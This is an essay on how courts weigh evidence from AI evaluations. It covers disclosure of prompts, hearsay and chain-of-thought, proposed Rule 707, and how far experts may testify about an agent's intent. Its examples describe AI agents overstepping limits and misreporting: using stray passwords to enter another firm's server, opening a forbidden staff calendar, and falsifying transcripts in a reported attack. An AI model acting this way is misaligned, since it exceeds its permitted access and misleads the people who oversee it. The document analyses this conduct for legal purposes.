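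US courts do not always make parties disclose tests they ran but did not use. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors had included examples of ChatGPT's answers in their complaint. A federal judge in California refused to make them hand over their lawyers' other tests, because the choice of prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking. This protects lawyers' preparation for trial, but it also lets a party withhold tests that did not support its case.

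An expert who testifies gets less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an expert used a ChatGPT-based program in her work on the case. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the foundation to produce her prompts, because the other side may investigate an expert's methodology. The order is on hold until a district judge reviews it. If it stands, evaluators should expect to disclose the prompts they gave to the system they tested and to any AI model that helped them.

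These prompts can come out in litigation, as they did in a Texas case over a fatal explosion in Houston. During questioning before the trial, an engineer serving as an expert for 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M in a $61.5 million verdict, though other evidence may account for that. An evaluator who told an AI model to "find evidence that the agent was deceptive" would face the same line of questioning.

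AI graders also need their own error rates, and a single figure can mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts show deception. A grader catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49. Only 27% of the 67 transcripts it flags show deception. An expert who told the jury that the grader was "wrong about 5% of the time" would leave out that nearly three-quarters of its flags were wrong. An expert should therefore check a random sample by hand before using METR's AI-generated figures on why agents joined the Hugging Face attack.

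### Text that a machine wrote

Suppose the agent's chain of thought in the disputed run includes the line "This password belongs to the other firm, but I need the prices." If an employee had written that in an email, the defence might object that it was hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement.

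Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person says, writes or does. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit applied this to a Google Earth image in a case about which side of the Mexican border a man had been on. The court held that a marker on the image was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from coordinates, though it would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. A chain of thought comes from a far less predictable program, but it is not a person's statement either. Furman's committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

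Oddly, an AI agent's written reasons are in some ways easier to admit than an employee's. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under his proposal, the exceptions to the hearsay rule would help courts decide which AI statements to admit.

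One of those exceptions, Rule 803(3), would seem to suit a chain of thought well. It admits a person's statement about their state of mind at the time, such as an intention or plan, partly because people have little chance to forget or reinvent what they are thinking at that moment. But Chen and colleagues' experiments with hints showed that even a chain of thought written at the time can leave out a reason, so a judge who applied this exception should still want evidence from the agent's later actions.

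An evaluation report is different because it is a human statement. If the server's owner offers the company's March report to prove that the agent used stray passwords in 12 of 400 runs, the report raises a hearsay question, although a company's own statements are usually admissible against that company. If the owner offers it only to prove that the manager had a warning, it is not hearsay, but its relevance depends on whether the manager read it. Rule 104(b) requires the owner to present enough evidence for a jury to find that he did, and Furman uses a general version of this example to explain the rule.

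#### Authentic records can still be false

Whoever offers a transcript must also show that it is what they claim it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. A witness can describe the system that recorded the transcript and show that it produces accurate results, or a qualified person can certify the record in writing under Rule 902(13). According to the committee's note to that rule, the other side can still argue that the certified information is unreliable.

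The Hugging Face agents falsified transcripts. A certificate would correctly confirm that these files came from OpenAI's systems, but the files could still mislead jurors. The evaluator should compare a transcript with records that the agent could not alter, such as the logs of the server it entered.

Furman's committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present some evidence, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee mainly discussed fake audio and video, but the draft covers any item that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part", so it might cover a transcript that an agent had rewritten. The committee has not proposed the rule for adoption, partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

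#### Cross-examining the evaluator

Lawyers can't question the agent under oath, so it matters more that they can question whoever ran the tests. That person knows which prompts the team abandoned, which runs crashed and who decided what counted as an entry.

In a criminal trial, the defendant may have a constitutional right to question the person who ran the tests. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use one forensic expert to relay the statements of an absent analyst who had tested the drugs, if the analyst had made those statements for use in a prosecution. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on the absent analyst's report without telling the jury what it says, and that most seem to forbid it. Prosecutors who commissioned the 400 runs should therefore call someone who carried them out. The company's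 March report is less likely to raise this problem, because the team wrote it to decide on a release rather than for use in a prosecution.

Civil courts are more flexible. An expert may rely on another team's tests if experts in the field would reasonably do so, but an expert who cannot explain how that team chose its prompts will be easy to challenge.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses AI. It does not clearly apply if a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works. Nicole Owens, a federal defender, told the committee that copying a phone's contents may not require an expert, but using an AI tool to infer relationships between people from that data produces something much more like an expert's opinion.

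The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that the draft would have required "machine-generated evidence" to meet the standards of Rule 702 if no expert presented it and Rule 702 would have applied to the same testimony from a human witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments. On 10 June 2025, the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, voted to publish the draft.

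Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) describes a sceptical hearing on the draft rule in January 2026. Of the 59 written comments the committee received by the February deadline, three supported the draft without changes, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Other critics also worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might encourage lawyers to do without one. The Department of Justice said it would rather have no Rule 707, because the problem had not yet appeared in court. Owens replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence.

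At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee favoured a revised version of Rule 707 that replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", removed the exemption for simple instruments and required advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. But the committee decided not to publish this version until it had heard from technical experts and lawyers in the autumn. The Standing Committee treated Rule 707 only as an item for information at its June meeting.

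When the experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026, they struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software, a distinction lawyers would need to tell whether the rule applied, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest date for any version of the rule more than three years away.

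The revised draft would have covered less evaluation evidence than its title, "Evidence Produced by Artificial Intelligence", suggests. Its most important condition is that Rule 702 would apply to the same statement from a human witness.

| Evidence in the server case | Would the revised Rule 707 apply? |
|---|---|
| An evaluator testifies that the agent entered the server in 280 of 400 runs | No, because an expert presents it and Rule 702 applies |
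| The server's log records the agent's login | Probably not, because it records an event and gives no opinion |
| The agent's chain of thought says that it needs the prices | Probably not, because a person who described their own plan would not be giving an expert opinion |
| A technician prints out another model's conclusion that the agent acted deceptively | Yes |
| The agent, when someone asks it a month later, explains why it entered | Unclear, because this could be an account of its own reasons or an analysis of how software behaves |

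Rule 707 would have done the most good in the fourth row. An AI grader's conclusion about deception can look like a neutral measurement, and jurors could hear it from someone who cannot explain how the grader works. Without Rule 707, a judge can still exclude the grader's output under Rule 403 if it is likely to mislead the jury, but it is unclear whether the party offering it must first prove that the grader is reliable.

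The committee's draft note is useful even if the rule never takes effect. Under it, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output could be reproduced, whether independent evaluators had tested it, and whether the other side had access. They would usually exclude a result if nobody could explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies showed a low error rate. That condition is sensible for an AI grader, whose answer the jury is supposed to believe, but it makes less sense for the agent under test, because proving that the agent entered a server doesn't require explaining how the agent works.

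### Tests for memorised text and images

Judges have already weighed AI test results in copyright and trade mark cases. The main question has been whether a model can reproduce its training material. The parties have argued over how far a tester may go to make it do so, which depends on what the test has to prove.

In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Meta's side used prompts designed to make the models repeat their training data, and no model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the text to matter, and rejected the authors' argument that these snippets harmed them. Aggressive prompting strengthened the evidence here because Meta wanted to prove that its models could not reproduce much of the books.

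Meta's result applied only to the books and prompts tested. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, although it had not memorised most books. An expert who cited Meta's result as evidence that Llama does not memorise books would have been wrong.

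In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters set out to prove that a model could reproduce protected text. It asked ChatGPT, in simple prompts, for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and the answers largely matched the originals. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The Munich Regional Court decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the model must have memorised them. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers because such simple prompts had not provoked them. This was a first-instance judgment, but its reasoning about the test is convincing, because a prompt that only names a song contains almost none of its lyrics and so cannot explain the match.

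In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), an English case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, Getty produced images with distorted versions of its watermarks and claimed that they infringed its trade marks. Some of its prompts copied captions from its own website, and Stability AI objected that real users would not write such prompts. For the trade mark claim, Getty had to show what happened in actual use in the UK, not just that the model could produce a watermark. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found limited infringement by early versions of the model, but rejected the claim for later ones because there was no evidence that even one user in the UK had generated a watermark with them.

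## Should a technical expert state the conclusion on intent?

An evaluator with good test results should tell the court what the AI system appears to have been aiming at, but should normally let the judge or jury decide whether that amounts to intent in law. The rules of evidence often leave the evaluator free to state that conclusion. For example, Rule 704(b) does not stop an expert from saying that an AI agent intended something, because the agent is not the defendant.

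Forensic psychiatrists, who examine defendants and testify about them, have faced a similar choice for much longer. *Ultimate Opinion Prescriptions* (Rogers and Ewing, 1989) traces the complaints about their testimony to 1843, when an English jury found Daniel McNaughtan not guilty by reason of insanity.

### The dispute over psychiatrists

After John Hinckley's acquittal in 1982, the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published a statement on the insanity defence. The APA wanted psychiatrists to testify fully about a defendant's diagnosis, mental state and motives, in everyday as well as clinical terms, but not to answer the legal question. It argued that answering "yes" or "no" to that question requires "a leap in logic" from medical concepts to legal or moral ones. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's mental health standards, an expert should not give an opinion that requires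 a conclusion of law, or a moral or social value judgement that belongs to the judge or jury.

The APA also observed that psychiatrists for the two sides often agree about the nature and even the extent of the defendant's disorder, in a passage that *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* (2006) reproduces. The jury still hears one of them say "sane" and the other "insane". AI evaluators could end up in the same position. Two of them might accept every number from the server tests, in which the agent entered the server in 280 of 400 runs, but in only 8 of 400 when it already had the freight prices. One might say that the agent intended to enter, because it mostly stayed out once it had the prices. The other might disagree because nobody had shown that the agent knew it had no permission. Jurors would think they were hearing a scientific dispute, when the experts disagreed only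 about the definition of intent.

Goldstein's *The Psychiatrist's Guide to Right and Wrong* breaks the APA's case into four claims: that contradictory conclusions confuse jurors, that experts who give them take over the jury's job, that the public disagreement damages psychiatry's reputation, and that psychiatrists have no expertise in legal or moral questions. Goldstein finds that neither science nor the law of evidence supports the APA's position, although a wish to protect the profession's image might. A professional body may have good reason to advise its members to be careful for the sake of that image, but this is a poor reason for a judge to keep useful evidence from a jury.

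### Is intent a question for an expert?

Stephen Morse, a law professor and forensic psychologist, makes a stronger case for leaving the conclusion to the jury. In *The Ethics of Forensic Practice* (2008), he argues that legal tests of a person's mental state are partly normative. A clinician can investigate how well a defendant understood what she was doing, but how much understanding she needed to be legally responsible is a value judgement. An expert who answers that question is "entering the jury box as the 13th juror". Morse thinks long experience of similar cases doesn't help, because the question isn't a matter of professional expertise.

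The trials of Andrea Yates, who drowned her five children, show how much can depend on this judgement. Slobogin (2008), in *Experts, Mental States, and Acts*, notes that the prosecution argued that she could still tell the killings were wrong, not that she was faking her mental illness. This argument succeeded at her first trial and failed at her second. Agreement about her illness did not settle the legal question, though the different verdicts don't prove that the juries applied different standards, since no two trials are identical.

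Morse's argument applies to some mental elements more than others. Recklessness in the Model Penal Code requires an "unjustifiable" risk and a "gross" deviation from law-abiding conduct, and no test of an AI agent can measure either. Knowledge requires practical certainty, so somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough. Purpose is closer to an ordinary fact. Whether Bob set fire to his garage for the insurance money has a true answer, even if it is hard to find. The argument is strong against an evaluator who calls the manager in the server case reckless, but much weaker against one who says the agent entered the server to get the prices.

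Courts have long allowed experts to answer factual questions that decide a case. In *Grismore v. Consolidated Products* (1942), a farmer fed his turkeys a product called E Emulsion, and many of them died. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to let an expert on raising turkeys testify that the product had killed them, even though the cause of death was the only question for the jury.

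The APA's claim about expertise is also only partly right. Goldstein cites two psychiatrists, Ciccone and Clements, who argue that an expert who relates a disorder to the legal test is completing the scientific process. That is plausible when the test consists of factual questions, such as whether a man knew what property he owned when he made his will, but less so when the expert has to choose a threshold. Similarly, the evaluators who put an unrelated document in the agent's folder are the right people to explain why it mattered that the agent still entered the server in 276 of 400 runs. But they know no better than a juror whether a side effect the agent thought 90% likely should count as intended.

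The case against experts stating the conclusion is strongest for the word "intent". Morse advises psychiatrists to avoid even diagnoses in court. People with the same diagnosis can behave very differently, and the psychiatrists' manual warns that its categories were not designed to answer legal questions. Morse would rather hear what John Hinckley believed and what Hinckley meant to achieve by shooting the president than hear experts argue over whether he had schizophrenia or some other disorder.

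A laboratory finding of "intent" can also mislead jurors, because evaluators may not use the word as jurors do. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition could apply even to a thermostat, whereas purpose in the Model Penal Code requires a "conscious object". Jurors who hear that the agent "intended to enter the server" may assume that it was conscious and knew it was doing wrong, although the evaluators tested neither. A psychiatrist's testimony that a defendant "believed" something is less likely to mislead jurors, because they already use the word in the same way.

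### Do jurors follow the expert's conclusion?

Opponents of such testimony worry that jurors will adopt a confident expert's conclusion without examining it. Fulero and Finkel (1991), in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, tested whether hearing the conclusion changes verdicts. They gave mock jurors one of ten versions of an insanity case, in which experts testified for the defence, the prosecution, both or neither. When experts did testify, they went to one of three levels:

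- **Diagnosis only.** The expert named the defendant's disorder.
- **Penultimate issue.** The expert answered the question in the legal test, such as whether the defendant understood that the act was wrong.
- **Ultimate issue.** The expert said whether the defendant was sane or insane.

The level of testimony had no effect on the pattern of verdicts. Jurors may have inferred the missing conclusion or wrongly remembered hearing it, and there was some evidence for this explanation. The ideas jurors used to make sense of the case accounted for between 50% and 67% of the variation in their verdicts (R² = .500 to .668), and the level of testimony did not significantly change this.

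The result counts against the fear that jurors will simply copy the expert, but it counts equally against the claim that they need to hear the conclusion. A study can also find no difference because it is too small. Suppose 100 people had heard each level of testimony and about half of them had convicted. The standard error of the difference between two levels would be:

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07

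A study of that size would usually miss a real difference of 10 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to defendants.

In *Does expert psychological testimony inform or influence juror decision making?* (1997), participants watched a simulated sexual abuse trial in which the child witness was either calm and confident or emotional and confused. Some heard no expert. Others heard an expert summarise the research once, summarise it twice, or summarise it and then present a hypothetical scenario that linked it to the facts of the case. Only the repeated summary made the child's testimony more persuasive. The hypothetical scenario made jurors more alert to behaviour associated with abuse. The first result gives some support to Judge Gurfein's worry in *Marx v. Diners' Club* that repetition would impress the jury. The second suggests that jurors can learn from an expert who connects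 general findings to the case.

In *Expert testimony and the effects of a biological approach* (2010), 428 undergraduates read a transcript of a murder trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. The researchers varied the illness described in rebuttal, whether the evidence was biological or psychological, and how strong it was. Each of the twelve combinations had only about 36 readers on average. The researchers did not vary whether an expert stated the conclusion, so the study cannot settle this dispute.

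Verdicts in real trials suggest that jurors are hard to persuade. In a New York County study cited by Slobogin, claims of diminished responsibility failed in ten of eleven contested jury trials and in all five trials before a judge alone. But these figures do not show how the claims would have fared without an expert, and the experts in these trials supported the defendants. Jurors might be more receptive to an expert who supports the prosecution.

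Rogers and Ewing concluded in 1989 that the arguments for banning such opinions rested more on emotion and speculation than on definitive findings. Experiments since then have done little to change that. None of them involved an AI system, and jurors may defer more to an expert on an unfamiliar machine than to an expert on human behaviour.

### What happens if the expert stays silent?

Braswell, whose article on Rule 704(b) is one of Goldstein's sources, argues that an expert's conclusion helps jurors connect complicated findings to the crime. Rudolph Giuliani, then a senior Justice Department official, said psychiatric evidence would be "gobbledy-gook" if the psychiatrist never drew a conclusion. The same could be true of the server tests, because a juror who hears the figures 280, 8 and 276 may not see why the last one matters.

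Slobogin argues that without an expert, jurors are more likely to rely on mistaken ideas about mental illness, and to assume from what a defendant did that he was sane and meant to do it. According to National Law Review's *Junk Science or Relevant Evidence*, Justice Jackson made a similar point in *Diaz*, writing that expert evidence about a defendant's condition could cast doubt on a mental state that jurors "might otherwise" assume too easily.

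Mistaken ideas about AI could push jurors toward or away from finding intent. One juror might imagine a scheming robot from a film, while another might insist that software only does what someone told it to do. An evaluator can correct both by describing which explanations the tests ruled out. This is a good reason to let the evaluator discuss the agent's aims, but the evaluator can do that without saying whether the agent met a legal standard.

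An expert who avoids stating the conclusion may convey it anyway. While Congress was considering Rule 704(b), a Senate subcommittee discussed a hypothetical mother who killed her son because she thought he was Satan. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck said that an expert should report that she had mistaken her son's identity, if the examination confirmed it. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether that necessarily meant she had not intended to kill her child. Halleck's expert would have followed the rule, but jurors could easily have inferred the expert's opinion on her intent.

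The appeals court in *United States v. Edwards* (1987) accepted that the rule mainly "changes the style of question and answer", and that all the clinical facts remain admissible. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* concludes that the rule is unnecessary and encourages "indirect and incomplete testimony". The criticism is fair where the conclusion follows directly from the facts, as in Specter's example, but less fair where jurors must make a further judgement. For example, jurors who accept that the agent entered the server to get the prices still have to decide whether anyone was reckless.

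An explicit conclusion is also easier to challenge than an implied one. If the evaluator says that the agent was trying to get the prices, a defence lawyer can ask whether it might have mistaken the password for part of its instructions, and whether anyone tested that. If the evaluator only hints at the agent's aim, the lawyer may have to state the damaging conclusion before attacking it.

Gurfein doubted that cross-examination was enough, but the expert in his case was telling the jury what the law required, and a lawyer cannot disprove an opinion about the law by pointing to a missing experiment. Slobogin (1989), in *Ultimate Issue Issue*, suggests limiting opinion testimony unless the other side can test it by questioning the expert about the data and calling rebuttal evidence. To test testimony about an AI system, the other side would also need a chance to run the system.

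### Where the comparison with psychiatry fails

Psychiatrists and courts share what Morse calls a folk psychological model of the mind, in which people act because of what they want and believe. If someone asks why you are reading an article, you might say you want to learn about its subject, rather than describe what your neurons are doing. Everyone in court accepts that a defendant has beliefs, even though a psychiatrist may be wrong about what they were.

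It is not settled whether an AI system has intent. Morse wrote in 2008 that machines "may cause harm, but they cannot do wrong". He was contrasting people with mechanisms, not discussing language models, but a defence lawyer could quote the remark against an evaluator today. Researchers also disagree about whether human words such as "lied" and "wanted" suit these systems. An evaluator who testifies that the agent "wanted the prices" may seem to take a side on what kind of thing the agent is, as well as on what it did. An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by claiming only functional intent, which requires no view on consciousness.

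Morse also warns experts not to replace reasons with mechanisms. In 2005 the Supreme Court banned the death penalty for murders committed at 16 or 17. Professional bodies had urged it to rely on brain scans showing that the cortex keeps maturing into the twenties. Morse thinks the Court was right not to rely on them, because studies of behaviour had already shown that adolescents are less rational on average, and the scans only helped to explain why. Similarly, evidence that training rewarded the agent for finishing its tasks may explain how a tendency arose, but it does not show that the agent entered this server to get the prices.

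AI evaluators have a large advantage over psychiatrists because they can often repeat the event. Morse discusses *People v. Weinstein* (1992), in which a man killed his wife and his lawyers argued that a cyst pressing on his brain had left him unable to control himself. Morse would ask whether the man had lost control in other rages, before or since. The man had no such history, so Morse thought the cyst showed little. Nobody could repeat the couple's argument 400 times, half of them without the cyst, but evaluators can do something very close to that with the agent.

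This difference undermines an argument for treating AI evaluators leniently. Slobogin would let experts testify about a defendant's past state of mind without the scientific proof that courts usually require. His main reasons are that there may be no single true account of a defendant's jumbled thoughts, that science has no good way to measure them, and that researchers cannot ethically recreate a crime. He adds that criminal defendants have a constitutional right to tell their story effectively. To keep out experts who merely tell stories, he would require experts to consider the factors that experienced colleagues regard as important, preferably with a standard interview protocol.

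Most of these reasons do not apply to the server case. Evaluators can recreate the task in a sealed environment and count how often the agent enters. The agent is not on trial and has no account of its own to give. By Slobogin's reasoning, a court should expect proper experiments from an AI evaluator who could have run them. If the developer has deleted the model, the evaluator's position is closer to a psychiatrist's, but AI evaluators have no method for deciding why an agent acted that is as established as psychiatrists' diagnostic criteria and ways of detecting faked symptoms.

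Reruns show how the model behaves in similar conditions, but the evaluator still has to infer why it acted in the run that caused the harm. A court also cannot use reruns to decide how much foresight the law should demand.

### How far should an evaluator go?

Slobogin divides testimony about a mental state into five levels, each requiring more inference than the one before. The server examples below apply his scheme to an AI agent.

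| Level | Psychiatric example | Server example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | The defendant talks to himself | The agent used the password and copied the prices |
| Interpretation of the behaviour | He is hallucinating | Having the prices already makes the agent much less likely to enter |
| General category | He has schizophrenia | The agent tends to finish tasks by using whatever access it finds |
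| State of mind at the time | His illness kept him from understanding what he was doing | In the disputed run, the agent entered in order to get the prices |
| Legal conclusion | He was legally insane | The agent had the intent that the statute requires |

He would let psychiatrists testify to everything except the legal conclusion, though he admits that they go beyond science when they describe a person's state of mind at the time of the act. An AI evaluator who has run good controls can support that kind of statement better than a psychiatrist can.

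The most cautious position is that experts should describe only behaviour. This suits evaluators who measured only how often a system did something, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra, because no expert should infer a system's aims from such a rate alone. But where evaluators have tested the aim, describing only behaviour leaves the inference about aims, which is the hardest one, to the people least prepared to make it. Even Morse, who wants experts to leave the legal conclusion to the judge or jury, asks them to give the "thickest possible description" of what a defendant perceived, wanted, believed and intended.

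Evaluators can go further and state functional intent under a definition they give. The evaluator would tell the jury that the agent acted in order to get the prices, that this means it mostly stopped entering once it had them, and that the tests did not examine consciousness or knowledge of wrongdoing. Jurors would benefit from the evaluator's expertise, and the other side would have a specific claim to attack. The main risk is that jurors will forget the definition. If Fulero and Finkel's participants did remember conclusions that no expert had stated, real jurors might also turn "functional intent" into "intent". The evaluator can reduce this risk by saying what the agent was trying to get and avoiding the word "intent".

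The remaining position is that the expert should state the legal conclusion when the court asks for it. This is most defensible before a judge sitting without a jury, who can explain what the law requires and give written reasons for accepting or rejecting the answer. Even then, the judge would do better to divide the legal test into factual questions, such as whether the agent predicted that the password would open another firm's server. The evaluator could then answer the questions that the evaluation covered and say which ones it did not.

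Morse suggests that psychiatrists who must give a legal conclusion say the question is for the judge or jury, but add that in their experience, courts do or do not find that people like the defendant meet the standard. An AI evaluator cannot yet say this honestly, because courts have not decided enough cases about the intent of AI agents for anyone to have that experience.

Most evaluators who have tested for functional intent do best to state their finding under a declared definition, but their clients may want more. Morse reports that lawyers often ask him to recommend someone else when he refuses to give a diagnosis or a legal conclusion. He can afford to lose the work because he has a tenured university post. An evaluator who depends on litigation fees would find it harder to refuse, unless other evaluators refused too.

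## How should findings on capability and intent be worded?

A report on an AI system should state what the evaluators observed, how often it recurred, what made it stop, and which explanation fits the results better. It should not give the probability that an explanation is true, because that depends on evidence the evaluators did not examine. Forensic scientists already work under similar rules, most of which suit AI evaluators. The hardest to follow is the requirement that every probability have a basis.

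### Source, activity and offence

Suppose a laboratory finds fibres on a victim's coat. Lawyers may want to know whether the fibres came from the suspect's jacket, whether the suspect grabbed the victim, and whether that was an assault. Forensic scientists call these the source, activity and offence levels of the hierarchy of propositions. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, usually one side's account of what happened.

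The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, places intent at the offence level. An expert may testify that there was a wound but not that there was a "wounding", which is a legal term. The Regulator tells experts asked to go further that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers".

Readers can mistake a strong finding at one level for a strong finding at a higher one. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives an example in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. A man accused of a sexual assault has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it got there through ordinary social contact. A laboratory could report overwhelming evidence that the DNA is hers, but nobody disputes that, and jurors might take it as overwhelming evidence of the assault. It would be more useful to assess how much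 DNA each explanation would leave behind. An AI evaluator can mislead in the same way by stressing its certainty that the agent's account logged in to a server when the dispute is about why it did so.

An evaluator can state at the activity level that "the agent entered the server to get the prices" if this means only that the agent's behaviour depended on whether it still needed the prices. A strict reader of the Regulator's guidance might object that this is already a statement about intent, but the activity level covers conduct of every kind, including conduct that is neither voluntary nor conscious. It does not cover the statement that "the agent had criminal intent".

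The Regulator also warns that words for the same act, such as "gripped" and "throttled", or "coughed" and "spat", can carry different meanings. AI evaluators have to make similar choices between "opened" and "broke into", or between "left out" and "concealed".

### The likelihood ratio

ENFSI asks experts to compare at least two propositions and say how much more probable the findings are under one than under the other:

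likelihood ratio = P(findings if A is true) / P(findings if B is true)

A ratio of 1 means the findings don't help to choose between A and B. A ratio of 50 means they are 50 times more probable if A is true than if B is true. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), nearly sixty European laboratories were working towards this approach, which the institute had used since 2010.

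The ratio is easy to misread. Suppose 20% of shoes have the sole pattern that police found at a crime scene. If someone other than the suspect left the mark, the probability that the suspect's shoes match it is 20%. The probability that someone else left the mark could be much higher, because if 10,000 other people could have been there, about 2,000 of them would have matching shoes. The mistake is to treat the probability of the findings, if the suspect is innocent, as the probability that the suspect is innocent, given the findings. Lawyers call this error the prosecutor's fallacy, and statisticians call it transposing the conditional.

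### The objection in *R v T*

In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal objected to likelihood ratios that rest on weak data. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes the case. A jury had convicted T of murder partly because of shoeprints that matched his Nike trainers. In the laboratory's database, 20% of shoes had the same sole pattern, so the expert assigned the pattern a ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5. He assumed that half of the relevant trainers would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Including size and damage brought the combined ratio to about 100. The laboratory's scale called a ratio between 10 and 100 "moderate" support, and he used that phrase in his report without showing the calculation.

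At the trial he also said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that pattern over roughly ten years, while British shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. These figures made the pattern look much rarer than one in five, so the match looked much stronger.

The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. It criticised the expert for not showing how he reached his conclusion, and rejected the ratios themselves. The database contained only 8,122 shoes, while people in the UK buy some 42 million a year. The court said a mathematical approach is "only as good as the reliability of the data used", and that footwear experts should not use such formulas. It thought an expert could often say only that the shoes "could have made" the marks.

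Redmayne and colleagues agree that the expert should have shown his working, but they reject the wording "could have made". Many other shoes could have made the marks too, and jurors may assume that the prosecution would not mention the match unless it meant more than that. In *R v George*, a murder case, police had found a particle of firearm residue in the defendant's pocket. It emerged on appeal that the particle was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun. Saying that it "could have come" from the gun would have been true, but would not have helped the jury decide whether he had fired it.

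They also argue that data need only be good enough to support the expert's conclusion. A sample of 8,122 shoes may support "moderate" even if it could not support "very strong". The laboratory's database was more favourable to T than national sales figures were, and it may also have been a better comparison, because it came from the shoes of suspects, who may buy different trainers from the general public.

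Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a statement of principles in response, which *Evidence evaluation* (2011) expands on. *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* adds that the framework is a form of logic and does not depend on databases. Later English judgments have allowed evaluative opinions without reliable statistics if they have another sufficiently reliable basis.

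The critics are right that an expert who refuses to compare two explanations openly still has to compare them privately to reach any opinion. But the court's worry about false precision applies strongly to AI evaluators, who can measure an agent's behaviour very well yet have almost no data on what that behaviour shows about its aims.

### A ladder for AI reports

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent to book scans. The agent is allowed to use only the public booking page, but it opens the radiology department's staff calendar, finds a free slot and books it. Evaluators repeat the task in a copy of the hospital's systems, and the agent opens the calendar in 58 of 200 runs. When the request already lists the free slots, the agent opens the calendar in 6 of another 200 runs.

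| Step | What the report could state | What the evaluators need |
|---|---|---|
| What the logs show | The agent's account opened the staff calendar at 9.14 on 3 March | Logs that the agent could not alter |
| How often it recurs | The agent opened the calendar in 58 of 200 reruns (29%, 95% interval 23–36%) | The same model version, instructions and tools as on the day |
| What changes it | The agent opened it in 6 of 200 reruns (3%, 95% interval 1–6%) when the request listed the free slots | A control, such as a request with unrelated text of the same length |
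| Which explanation fits better | These results are more probable if the agent opened the calendar to find a slot than if it did so for an unrelated reason | A basis for the probability of the results under each explanation |
| Legal conclusion | We express no opinion on whether anyone had the state of mind that the offence requires | The trier of fact decides this |

Evaluators should stop at the highest step their work supports. A team with only logs can still write a useful report if the logs are good. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Evaluators can use these records to decide which explanations to test. The agent might have opened the calendar because someone had planted an instruction on a web page, because it had misunderstood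 the request, or because the code connecting the model to its tools had a fault.

The fourth step requires a likelihood ratio. Suppose the evaluators think that a drop like this has a probability of 0.8 if the agent opened the calendar to find a slot. They don't choose 1, because an agent with that aim might distrust the list and check the calendar anyway. The rival explanation is that the agent opens every calendar it can reach, whatever the task. In that case the list should make little difference, so they give the drop a probability of 0.05:

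0.8 / 0.05 = 16

The drop is therefore 16 times more probable if the agent was looking for a slot.

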